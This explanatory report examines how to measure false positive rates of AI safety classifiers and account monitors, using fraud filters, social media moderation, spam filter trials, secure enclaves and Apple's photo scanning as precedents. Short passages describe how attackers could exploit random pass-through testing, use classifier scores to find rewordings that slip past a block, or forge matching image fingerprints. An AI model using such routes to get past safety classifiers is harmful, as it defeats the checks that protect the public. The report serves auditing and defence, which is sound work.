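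The new systems also produce different false positives. A company's own security team might ask about a software flaw on Monday and remote access on Thursday, and match the pattern in OpenAI's example without doing anything wrong. The classifiers that screen individual requests still run alongside the new systems. A wrong block denies a user an answer, while a wrong Safety Case takes some of an analyst's time. With PSP, the consequences can be more serious, because OpenAI may use the signal to decide whether to take action against the customer.

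Account monitors and blocking classifiers also need different denominators for their error rates. If a system monitors 1,000 harmless accounts for a week and wrongly raises four alerts, its FPR is 0.4% per account per week. If those accounts sent 200,000 requests, the rate per request would be 0.002%. Comparing that with a blocking classifier's 0.05% would be meaningless, because each alert depends on a pattern in many requests and none of the requests was blocked.

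#### Whether the developer learns which flags were wrong

Anthropic writes in its announcement that human reviewers still add value by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives", and that many customers want those reviewers to be their own employees. The announcement doesn't describe any way for the reviewers' verdicts to reach Anthropic. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also doesn't use the stored data to train its models or classifiers. A reviewer could therefore repeatedly clear the same kind of false positive without Anthropic finding out, unless the customer complains.

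OpenAI says customers can investigate alerts in their own systems and choose to share relevant information with it, for example to appeal or to explain legitimate activity. This shows OpenAI some false positives but doesn't give a rate. Customers probably appeal mainly when an alert has led to action against them, and some won't share confidential material even then. Neither the announcement nor the API documentation mentions collecting verdicts on a random sample of alerts.

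A developer can learn more where its contracts let approved people read flagged content. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that under the company's 30-day retention rule, a small group of reviewers can read conversations that its automated systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks. Reviewers can measure precision from flagged conversations alone, but only for customers under these arrangements.

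For customers who allow no such access, the developer could ask for totals instead. When an analyst closes a Safety Case or a PSP alert, the customer's software could record it as "misuse", "harmless" or "unclear", and send the developer monthly counts of each. If 100 customers together closed 2,000 alerts in a quarter and marked 1,200 as harmless, central noise at ε = 1 would protect any single alert and add an error of about 1.4 to the harmless count, or 0.07 percentage points to the harmless share. Protecting a customer with up to 50 alerts would raise the error to about 3.5 points, which is still small enough to be useful.

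These totals would give the share of wrong alerts from monitoring. To learn about real-time blocks, the developer would also have to ask customers for verdicts on blocked requests, which they can find in their own logs if they keep logs. PSP's sampling policy could help estimate the base rate if it selects exchanges at random and OpenAI publishes the selection probability. A judge model could also label the conversations that customers store for monitoring, but the customers would have to agree to that use, since they gave the automated systems access to look for misuse, not to grade the classifier.

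## Learning from requests already blocked

Once a classifier blocks a request, nobody can see what the model would have answered or what the user would have done next. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision being evaluated also determines which cases get a label. A developer can have reviewers judge a random sample of blocked requests, let through a small random share of the requests it would otherwise block, or count how many blocks it reverses when users appeal.

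The problem is clearest in payment fraud, where the label comes from the outcome. A payment is labeled fraudulent if the cardholder later disputes it, so a blocked payment gets no label because there is no charge to dispute. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk on how the payments company Stripe tests its fraud filter, Manapat explains that these missing labels also make the next filter worse. In the talk's example, a model trained with the same method a year after the first did much worse because the first model's blocks had changed the data.

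Reviewers can label many of the requests a safety classifier blocks just by reading them, because a request for help with homework usually looks different from a request for a nerve agent. Fraud is harder to label this way, since a fraudulent order for a television can look exactly like an honest one.

### Letting a small share through

Suppose a fraud filter is about to block 10,000 payments. The company picks 2% of them at random, lets those 200 through, and waits about two months for disputes to arrive. If 150 of the 200 prove legitimate, about 7,500 of the 10,000 were legitimate, give or take 600.

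The general formula, called inverse-probability weighting, is

estimated false positives = Σ 1/πᵢ

The sum covers the payments the company let through that proved legitimate, and πᵢ is the probability that the system would let payment i through. Here each of the 150 payments counts as 1/0.02, or 50, for a total of 7,500.

The margin of 600 assumes that exactly 200 payments go through. If the system instead makes a separate 2% draw for each payment, that number varies, and the margin for the simple sum doubles to about 1,200. The company can bring the margin back to 600 by dividing the total weight of the legitimate payments by the total weight of all the payments it let through, then multiplying by 10,000.

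Pass-through data can also give the FPR. In an invented example from Manapat, a filter scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 with the highest scores. The company lets 5% of those through, and 1,000 of the 5,000 prove legitimate, so about 20,000 of the 100,000 were false positives. Another 890,000 legitimate payments had low scores. The FPR is therefore 20,000 / 910,000, or 2.2%. (Real fraud is much rarer than in this example. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at about one payment in 1,000.)

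Manapat recommends letting through more payments near the threshold, where the filter is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. This reduces losses but, as with importance weighting, a few large weights can make the estimate unstable. Suppose the company lets through 5% of payments near the threshold and 0.1% of those with very high scores. Each legitimate payment then counts as 20 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. If 140 of the first group and two of the second prove legitimate, the estimate is 140 × 20 + 2 × 1,000, or 4,800 false positives. One more legitimate payment with a very high score would add 1,000. Stripe's charts jumped when single payments with very large weights entered or left its 90-day average.

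Because people retry blocked payments, the company has to randomise whole sessions instead of single payments, as in a staged rollout. If each attempt had a separate 2% chance of being let through, someone who tried a stolen card ten times would have an 18% chance of getting through at least once.

### Why dangerous requests need another method

Stripe can measure its mistakes in dollars, and Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud that it deliberately lets through as a test. A developer can't set a similar budget for help with biological weapons, because one answer could contribute to many deaths. Attackers could also exploit the test. If the system randomly lets through 2% of the requests it would otherwise block, someone who sends 50 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Making the random choice once per account would stop simple retries,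 but attackers can open more accounts.

For these requests, the main substitute is a random audit, in which reviewers read the blocked request in full context. If the verdict depends on the reply, the developer can have the model write one in an isolated environment and show it only to authorised reviewers. But the developer then has to protect a collection of potentially dangerous replies, and still doesn't learn what the user would have done next.

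When a blocked request goes to a weaker model instead, reviewers can use the person's next message as evidence of whether the block was a mistake. For example, a pupil whose question about viruses was blocked may next ask about the rest of the worksheet, which suggests the question was schoolwork. However, people may behave differently after a worse answer.

A developer can also limit pass-through testing to requests that would do little harm even if the classifier was right to block them, such as elementary biology questions in the safety margin. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 blocked requests qualify. The developer lets 2% of them through, and reviewers find that 108 of those 120 are benign, which implies about 5,400 false positives. The other 4,000 requests had no chance of getting through, so the formula can't estimate how many of them are benign. The total could be anywhere from 5,400 to 9,400,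 before sampling error. If an audit of 200 of the remaining requests finds 40 benign ones, that adds about 800 false positives, for an estimated total of 6,200.

### Auditing blocks at random

Social media companies have much more experience with audits of this kind. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, and reviewers find 120 mistakes in a random sample of 1,000. An estimated 12% of the removals were mistakes, give or take 2 points, or about 120,000 posts. If users made a billion benign posts in the same period, the FPR is 0.012%, a thousandth of the error rate among removals.

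Meta uses this method. According to its *Precision* (2025), reviewers label samples of the content the company has acted on, and the company reports the result with a 95% range. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. Reviewers who know that every item in a sample was removed may tend to agree with the removal, so an auditor should mix in some posts that stayed up.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would moderate less aggressively and make fewer mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the company's estimate that one to two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding action against large spam attacks. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave Meta's first worldwide precision figures, which were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged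 about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

The report for the third quarter of 2025 also states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This is nearly an FPR, since very little content breaks the rules. The true figure was probably well below 0.1%. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* cites Meta's counts of over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram. That is about 53 million mistakes among "hundreds of billions" of posts. If there were at least 200 billion posts, the rate was about 0.026% or lower.

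Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) also reports that mistakes fell by more than 75% in the United States, but a fall in the number of mistakes can be misleading on its own. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 15% of them wrongly, and then cuts its mistakes by 75%, from 150,000 to 37,500. If 9% of its removals are still wrong, it must now be removing only about 417,000 posts. The FPR would have fallen by about three quarters, but correct removals would also have fallen, from 850,000 to about 379,000. Meta's American and worldwide figures aren't enough to tell how much of its improvement came from removing less, though it did say that it would rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

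Quarterly averages can hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If false positives double for two days out of 92, the quarterly total rises by only about 2%. A developer should therefore spread its audit over every day and investigate sudden jumps in the flag rate separately.

### What appeals can show

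Appeals take less work than audits because users pick out the cases, but this makes the appealed cases a poor sample of all removals. Suppose users appeal 5% of 1,000,000 removals, and the platform reverses 40% of those. If it decides every appeal correctly, 20,000 of the appealed removals were wrong and 30,000 were right. Nobody has checked the other 950,000, so the share of all removals that were wrong could be anywhere from 2%, if those were all right, to 97%, if they were all wrong.

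Real appeals leave a similar range. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers removals of ordinary, unpaid posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. (Some appeals concern removals from earlier periods, so the percentages are approximate.)

| Reason for removal | Removals | Share appealed | Share of appeals reversed | Reversals as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
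| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| All removals | 23,800,120 | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook reversed 2.5% of its removals for both cybersecurity and hateful conduct. But few people appealed the cybersecurity removals, perhaps because automated accounts had posted much of the content. As a result, a much larger share of cybersecurity appeals succeeded, which makes those removals look far worse if judged by appeals alone. Based on these figures, the share of mistakes among all removals could be anywhere from 3.3% to 94%.

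Reversal rates tend to be higher for disputes that people pursue further. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, did so in more than three quarters of its rulings, but Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* notes that some were default rulings because the platform hadn't sent the content. None of these percentages is an estimate of the error rate among all removals.

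A platform can get a much better estimate by also having its appeals team review a random sample of removals that nobody appealed. In the earlier example, suppose the team finds that 105 of 1,000 unappealed removals were wrong. That implies about 100,000 mistakes among the 950,000 unappealed removals. Adding the 20,000 reversals brings the total to about 120,000, or 12% of all removals. The appeals themselves still help show what kinds of mistakes the classifier makes.

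Users of an AI model may appeal even less often, since rephrasing a request or trying another model is usually quicker.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must also break down accuracy by official EU language. But platforms have used different definitions of error.

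Until 2025, Meta used the "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. Meta reported a rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025, but cautioned that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". The rate depends partly on how often people appeal, so a platform could lower it by making appeals harder. For ordinary posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. These rates are all higher than the overall 4.1%, probably because the overall figure also includes automated account closures, which far outnumber removed posts.

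Large platforms published their first standardised reports by the end of February 2026, using the template described in the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The template covers accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right), precision, and recall (the detection rate). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for eight platforms.

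If all three figures describe the same set of items, they also reveal what share of those items broke the rules:

base rate = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The numerator is the share of all verdicts that are wrong. The denominator is the number of wrong verdicts, both misses and false positives, per item that broke the rules. The last column of the table shows the results of this formula, which are approximate because platforms rounded their figures.

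| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
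| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |

The platforms evidently measured accuracy on different kinds of material. Facebook's figures are consistent with a set of mostly harmless posts. TikTok's are consistent with a set in which nearly everything broke the rules, perhaps videos its systems had already flagged. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set of verdicts, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 89%. Snapchat might have averaged each figure over countries, since Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported results by country instead of by language.

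The FPR depends heavily on which material is measured. TikTok's three figures imply that its systems flagged at least 40% of the harmless items in the set it measured. The rate would be far lower among all uploads. TikTok removed about 0.5% of uploaded videos worldwide in late 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If 2.4% of those removals were wrong, as TikTok's precision in the EU suggests, the FPR would be about 0.012%.

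TikTok describes the 97.6% as the share of automated decisions "confirmed as correct", in a statement quoted by Social Media Today (2026). That could mean that reviewers checked a random sample, or that TikTok counted every decision as correct unless an appeal reversed it. In the example with a million removals, precision would be 98% if only reversed appeals counted as errors, but 88% based on the random audit. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed in late 2025, or 4.8%, which is twice the 2.4% error share it reported for automated decisions in the EU.

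Accuracy is an especially poor guide to false positives. YouTube's accuracy for user content was 98.9%, even though its automated systems caught only 0.15% of the violations. A filter that never flagged anything would have scored about the same. Accuracy is also hard to compare over time. TikTok reported 99.1% for the second half of 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and 91.8% a year later. Its moderation may have got worse, or the new template may have changed what the company measured.

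### Spam folders and "not spam" clicks

Spam filters have an advantage that other filters lack, because the user can open the spam folder and see what the filter caught. In 2015, Somanchi (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t*, wrote that under 0.05% of wanted mail in Gmail landed in the spam folder. Read this way, the figure is an FPR, and someone who received 10,000 wanted messages a year would lose fewer than five. It is now a historical figure, but Gmail had already improved a great deal by then. Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) reports a test with newsletter subscriptions in which Gmail misfiled 2.97% and Hotmail 18.2%. (Independent spam-filter trials also test such claims from outside.)

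Somanchi's post doesn't explain how Google measured the 0.05%. An obvious source of labels is the "not spam" button, but most mistakes go unreported if few people check their spam folder. Jackson (2007), a Gmail product manager, recalls in *How our spam filter works* that he eventually stopped checking his own because he never found legitimate mail there. Most users probably have less interest in spam filtering than he did.

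Suppose a filter sends 10,000 wanted messages to the spam folder, people notice 5% of them, and they click "not spam" on half of those. The provider sees 250 clicks, or one for every 40 errors. This undercount can get worse as the filter improves. If the number of errors halves and people then check the folder half as often, clicks fall by 75%, which overstates the 50% drop in errors.

The clicks also overrepresent mail that people were expecting. Someone waiting for a password reset will search the spam folder, but few people look for an invitation they don't know about. Spammers can distort the count further by opening accounts and marking their own mail as wanted.

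A provider could avoid most of these biases by asking a random group of users to each label ten randomly chosen messages from their spam folders, since only recipients know whether they wanted a message. The provider would need to weight each answer by the number of messages in that user's folder, because ten messages are a larger share of a small folder than of a large one. People who don't respond could still differ from those who do, so the provider should also report the response rate.

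## Checking a developer's figure from outside

Outside testers have examined Fable 5's safeguards, but mainly to see how hard they are to bypass. When Anthropic redeployed the model, it wrote that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. In the redeployment announcement, Anthropic states that the new classifier stops one reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but not how often it blocks benign requests. No outside body appears to have published an FPR for the model, and the closest results are the block rates on benchmarks.

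### What each level of access can show

Audits of algorithms range from checking documents to testing outputs and inspecting a system's inner workings, as DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, a paper by a group of UK regulators, explains. What an auditor can claim about an FPR depends on the access they have:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Send prompts and count visible blocks | The FPR on those prompts, on those dates |
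| Classifier scores | See how close each prompt came to a block | How that FPR would change at other thresholds |
| Supervised test where the data is held | Run the classifier on private traffic and take away only totals | The FPR on that traffic |
| Full records | Draw a random sample and label it | The production FPR for the period the records cover |

An auditor with a paid account can't confirm an overall false positive rate but can work out what would have to be true for the developer's figure to be correct. Suppose a developer claims a rate of 0.05%, and the auditor finds that the classifier blocks 8% of benign biology questions. If such questions made up 0.625% of benign requests, they would account for the whole 0.05%, so the claim can be right only if their share is no higher. The auditor can compare this limit with published usage data.

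This works only for visible blocks, so it would have missed the original version of Fable 5's restriction on AI development.

An outside tester who can see a classifier's scores can tell how easily a low false positive rate could rise. Suppose two classifiers block any prompt that scores above 0.50, and neither blocks any of 6,000 benign prompts. The first never gives a score above 0.20, while the second gives 40 of the prompts scores between 0.45 and 0.50. If the developers lower both thresholds to 0.45, the first classifier still blocks nothing, but the second blocks those 40 prompts, or 0.67%. Developers have a good reason to keep scores private, though, because an attacker could use them to find which rewordings come closest to getting through.

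An auditor can make the strongest claim from full records, provided they are complete. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 also covered traffic on other companies' platforms, according to CyberScoop, so an auditor with access could have drawn a sample before the deletion date. To check that no records are missing, an auditor can send 300 ordinary requests from undisclosed accounts and look for them in the records. If all 300 are there with the right verdicts, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such requests are missing or have the wrong verdict.

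### Spam filters tested on private mailboxes

The best precedent for a supervised test is the Spam Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. From 2005 to 2007, it tested spam filters on private mailboxes without publishing the mail. Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, describe the procedure:

1. Each research group adapted its filter to a standard set of five commands, such as "classify this message".
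2. The groups submitted their filters before the organisers released the public test data.
3. The owners of the private mailboxes ran the filters on their own mail, one message at a time, in the order it had arrived.
4. After each verdict, the test software told the filter the correct answer, as an ideal user would.
5. The groups received the results but not the mail.

The filters could not use the network during the test, partly to protect privacy. The groups also ran the same filters on a public collection and sent in the results, so the organisers could compare the filters' rates on private and public data.

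The 2005 test covered 53 filters and 318,482 messages. The three private mailboxes belonged to people identified as Mr X, S. B. and T. M., and contained 9,038, 6,231 and 150,685 legitimate messages. The public collection had 39,399 legitimate messages from Enron, an energy company whose files a US regulator had released. The organisers added about 50,000 recent spam messages, altered to look as if Enron's staff had received them.

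The table shows the FPR of five of the filters, which is the share of legitimate mail they misfiled as spam. The last column gives the share of spam they missed in the public collection.

| Filter | Public | Mr X | S. B. | T. M. | Spam missed (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.11% | 10.47% |
| SpamProbe | 0.15% | 0.41% | 0.05% | 0.13% | 2.11% |
| ijsSPAM2 (Jozef Stefan Institute) | 0.23% | 1.52% | 0.16% | 0.36% | 0.95% |
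| 621SPAM1 (IBM) | 2.38% | 2.31% | 1.57% | 2.17% | 0.20% |
| crmSPAM3 (Mitsubishi Electric) | 2.56% | 0.58% | 0.34% | 0.28% | 0.15% |

In a preliminary analysis, Cormack and Lynam found that results on the artificial public collection differed from those on real, private mailboxes no more than results on the private mailboxes differed from each other. They had expected the public collection to give very different results.

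The private mailboxes differed a lot, however, so a single rate describes them poorly. The filter from the Jozef Stefan Institute, which ranked first overall, misfiled 1.52% of Mr X's legitimate mail and 0.16% of S. B.'s. Its rate of 0.23% on the public mail would have been a good estimate for S. B. but far too low for Mr X. For Mitsubishi's filter, the public rate was four to nine times too high. The ranking of the filters was more stable, and Bogofilter and SpamProbe misfiled the least legitimate mail of the five filters in every mailbox. Bogofilter did so partly by letting through a tenth of the public spam, so an auditor should always publish the miss rate next to the FPR.

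#### Labels and categories

The mailbox owners' labels needed many corrections. Mr X had used a spam filter and reported the errors he noticed, but his records still listed 421 spam messages as legitimate. With those labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to misfile 4.5% of legitimate mail. The organisers ran several filters over the mailbox, and a person rechecked every message on which a filter disagreed with the label, until no more labels changed. Cormack (2006) argues in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* that a lack of complaints is not enough evidence that a filter was right, and warns that removing messages that are hard to classify biases the results.

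For S. B.'s mailbox, the organisers also published the type of each misclassified message, such as a newsletter, a mailing-list post or a personal letter. The owner of private AI traffic could similarly release the subject of each false positive without releasing the request. A developer would learn much more about what to fix from these subjects than from a total.

#### The later tests

In 2006, the organisers used newer mail from Mr X and S. B., along with two public collections, one in English and one in Chinese. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) reports that the Chinese mail was much easier to filter and S. B.'s was harder, but that results were otherwise "generally consistent".

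The 2007 test shows why a private check can still be worthwhile. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*, by Cormack, reports each filter's ranking error, which is how often a random spam message got a less suspicious score than a random legitimate one. This measures how well a filter separates the two kinds of mail across all thresholds, not its FPR. One filter from the South China University of Technology had an error of 0.012% on the public collection, the ninth best result. On Mr X's mail, its error was 4.8%, which ranked 30th out of 32. Most filters did not get that much worse, but the public results alone gave no warning that this one would.

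Another part of the 2007 test stopped telling the filters the correct answers after the first 10,000 public messages or the first 20,000 of Mr X's. For the filter that had done best on the public collection, the public error rose only from 0.0055% to 0.0086%. On Mr X's mail it rose tenfold, from 0.0076% to 0.079%, perhaps because his mailbox continued for another 140,000 messages. (The filter came from the organiser's own university, and Cormack disclosed that he was both a participant and the track's coordinator.)

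The main weakness of the TREC tests is that so few people supplied private mail. T. M.'s 150,685 legitimate messages are enough to estimate T. M.'s false positive rate precisely, but they are very little help in estimating how much the rate varies between people.

### Spam tests today

Virus Bulletin, a British security publication, still tests spam filters and publishes their false positives. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports on a 16-day test in May 2026. The testers sent every product the same 99,011 emails in real time, including 1,177 legitimate messages and 53 newsletters.

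Nine of the 11 products with published results misfiled none of the 1,177 legitimate messages. By the rule of three, each could still have an FPR of up to 0.25%, five times the rate Google gave for Gmail in 2015. Of the other two, the open-source filter Rspamd misfiled 39 messages (3.3%) and its premium version misfiled two (0.17%). Two errors are too few to show that the premium version is worse than the products with none. A product would need to complete about six such tests without an error to support a claim that its FPR is below 0.05%, and the vendor would probably have changed the software by then.

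Virus Bulletin penalizes false positives when it scores spam filters. A product's score is its spam catch rate minus five times its false positive rate, with a misfiled newsletter counted as a fifth of an error. Only products that misfile no legitimate mail can get the top award. A vendor therefore can't improve its score just by blocking more mail.

AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026), a similar test of antivirus programs, also estimates how common each wrongly flagged file is. This matters because blocking a program that millions of people use is worse than blocking one that hardly anyone has. AV-Comparatives warns that a detection rule that wrongly flags only rare files today could cause a major false alarm later. The test counts several false alarms from the same application as one, so its totals measure distinct mistakes, not the number of people affected.

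### Tests in secure enclaves

An enclave, the kind of sealed computing environment described earlier, allows a supervised test when neither side will hand over its material. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out how a model's owner and an outside evaluator can use one with PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The owner prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the test prompts and the code that scores the answers.
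2. One of them rents the enclave from a cloud provider. This gives that party only one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides check the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software.
4. Each side uploads its material and code, some of which it may redact.
5. Both sides review and approve the code before the test runs.

OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing time. The pilot timed the procedure but did not measure accuracy.

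In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model. The auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. The announcement gives no scores or error rates.

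The same arrangement would work for testing false positives. A customer could upload labelled requests, the developer could upload its classifier, and the enclave could release only the number of benign requests and how many of them were flagged. The developer would never see the requests, so the customer could reuse them on the next version. This would also remove the problem that kept the ARC Prize Foundation from running its private puzzles on Fable 5.

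The fingerprint proves which program ran in the enclave, but the developer might use different software or a different threshold in production. An auditor can check for this by sending a few hundred harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service. If the verdicts differ on more than a few prompts, the enclave's result doesn't reflect what users experience.

### Remote queries

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a remote-query audit, in which the data stays with the company. The auditor downloads mock data with the same structure as the real data, writes code that works on it, and submits the code for approval. If the company approves it, the company's server runs the code on the real data and the auditor receives only the answer.

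OpenMined set this up at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion for the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against extremist content online. Four outside researchers sent queries to the two companies, according to the UK government's profile *OpenMined*. LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each recording the post at the top of one user's feed in one session. OpenDP, which makes differential privacy software, adds that LinkedIn required noise in the answers and set each researcher's privacy budget, the total ε they could use.

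These audits studied how the companies recommended posts and videos, not how often a filter made mistakes. But the same method could easily produce flag rates by subject, or an FPR if the log also contained reviewers' labels. The privacy budget would limit how detailed the results could be. If an auditor splits a total ε of 1 evenly across ten counts, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 14 flags. That hardly matters for a subject with 5,000 flags, but it can hide the difference between 10 and 30.

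The company still prepares the data, approves the questions and sets the budget, so it could leave out a product or refuse an awkward question. An auditor should at least publish a list of the questions the company refused. NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for AI evaluations and draw on the results for voluntary standards, which could set rules for such cases.

### Scanning for child abuse images

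Some claimed error rates are too low for any audit to measure. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to compare photos that people uploaded to its iCloud storage service with a database of known child abuse images. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. By the rule of three, confirming this would require observing three trillion accounts, or several hundred for every person alive, for a year without seeing an error.

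*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* explains how Apple calculated its system's false positive rate. Apple tested the matching program on 100 million photos that weren't child abuse images, and three wrongly matched the database. It also tested 500,000 pornographic images of adults, and none matched. Apple then assumed an error rate of one in a million per photo, about 33 times the rate it had observed, and set the system to flag an account only after 30 matches.

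If errors are independent, the number of false matches in an account follows a binomial distribution. With n photos and an error rate of p, the chance of at least 30 false matches is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 30 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k photos out of n. Someone who uploads a million photos in a year should expect one false match, and the chance of 30 or more is about 1.4 × 10⁻³³. The chance reaches one in a trillion only at about 5.8 million photos. If the errors are independent, Apple's claim was therefore very cautious.

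But photos in the same account often resemble each other. Suppose someone has 10,000 photos in 333 sets of about 30 near-identical shots, and every photo in a set matches if one does. The chance of a false flag is then about 333 in a million, or one in 3,000. If the errors were independent, it would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹³. Few accounts look like this, but if one in a million did, the average rate over all accounts would be about one in three billion, more than 300 times Apple's limit. Testing 100 million unrelated photos can't rule this out, because the problem appears only among photos from the same account.

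The calculation also assumes that nobody causes errors on purpose. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers extracted the matching program from Apple's software and created unrelated images with identical fingerprints. Apple planned a second automated check and a human review before reporting anyone, which would have caught many such cases. It abandoned the whole system in December 2022.

The EU has had difficulty getting usable error figures from companies that scan messages. A temporary 2021 law allowed providers to scan voluntarily for child abuse material and required them to report their errors. In its December 2023 report on the law, the European Commission found the available data insufficient to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. Critics cite a finding by Germany's federal police that nearly half of the reports they received in 2024 involved nothing criminal under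 German law. This figure is a share of reports, not an FPR, and some of those reports were for images that broke a provider's rules or another country's law, so not all of them were classifier mistakes.

### How an audit can mislead

#### The classifier changes during the test

A three-month audit may measure more than one system, because a developer can change its classifiers while the audit is running. Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5 three weeks after launch and replaced the biology classifier in August, so a test from June to the end of August would have mixed results from three systems.

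An auditor can detect such changes by sending the same control prompts every week. These should be harmless requests close to the classifier's decision boundary, since almost any version will allow a plainly harmless request, such as one for a recipe. Suppose the classifier blocks 60 of 200 control prompts in the first week, and only two verdicts change when the prompts are repeated the same day. If 35 of those 60 get through a month later, the classifier has almost certainly changed, even if the developer announced nothing. The auditor should then report the two periods separately, with dates.

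An auditor who reuses a test set also needs some new prompts of the same types each time, in case the developer has trained the classifier to allow the old ones.

#### The developer recognises the auditor

A developer that knows which account belongs to the auditor could block fewer of that account's prompts. The auditor can check for this by sending the same 1,000 benign prompts from the known account and from accounts that someone else opened in the ordinary way. If the classifier blocks 50 prompts from the known account and 100 from the others, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

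A gap doesn't prove that the developer cheated, because the known account may have special permissions, like those Anthropic gives vetted security professionals. A system that considers an account's history could also become stricter with an auditor who sends hundreds of borderline prompts, which would make the measured rate too high. Spreading the prompts over many accounts and mixing them with ordinary requests reduces this problem. The auditor should get the developer's written permission before opening undisclosed accounts, since doing so might otherwise break the terms of service.

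#### The developer chooses the sample

Suppose half of a developer's benign requests come from a chat app, where the FPR is 0.02%, and half from a coding tool, where it is 0.30%. The overall FPR is 0.16%. If the developer gives the auditor 100,000 conversations from the chat app, the auditor will measure an FPR of about 0.02%, however carefully they label them.

The remedy is to commit to a sampling rule before anyone knows which requests it will select:

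1. The auditor and the developer write down the dates, the products, any exclusions, the sample size and the labelling policy.
2. The developer numbers every request in that period and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list, which would change if anyone later altered an entry.
3. The auditor selects requests using random numbers from a later public event, such as a lottery draw.
4. The developer supplies those requests, and the auditor reports how many were missing.

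Missing requests widen the range of possible values for the benign share. Suppose the auditor samples 400 flagged requests, of which 240 are benign, 140 are harmful and 20 are missing. The benign share is then between 60% and 65%, before accounting for sampling error.

Security testers already normally commit to a plan in advance. *Virus Bulletin VBSpam Q2 2026* (2026), a record kept by the industry standards body AMTSO, shows that Virus Bulletin posted its test plan on 1 April, a month before the test began.

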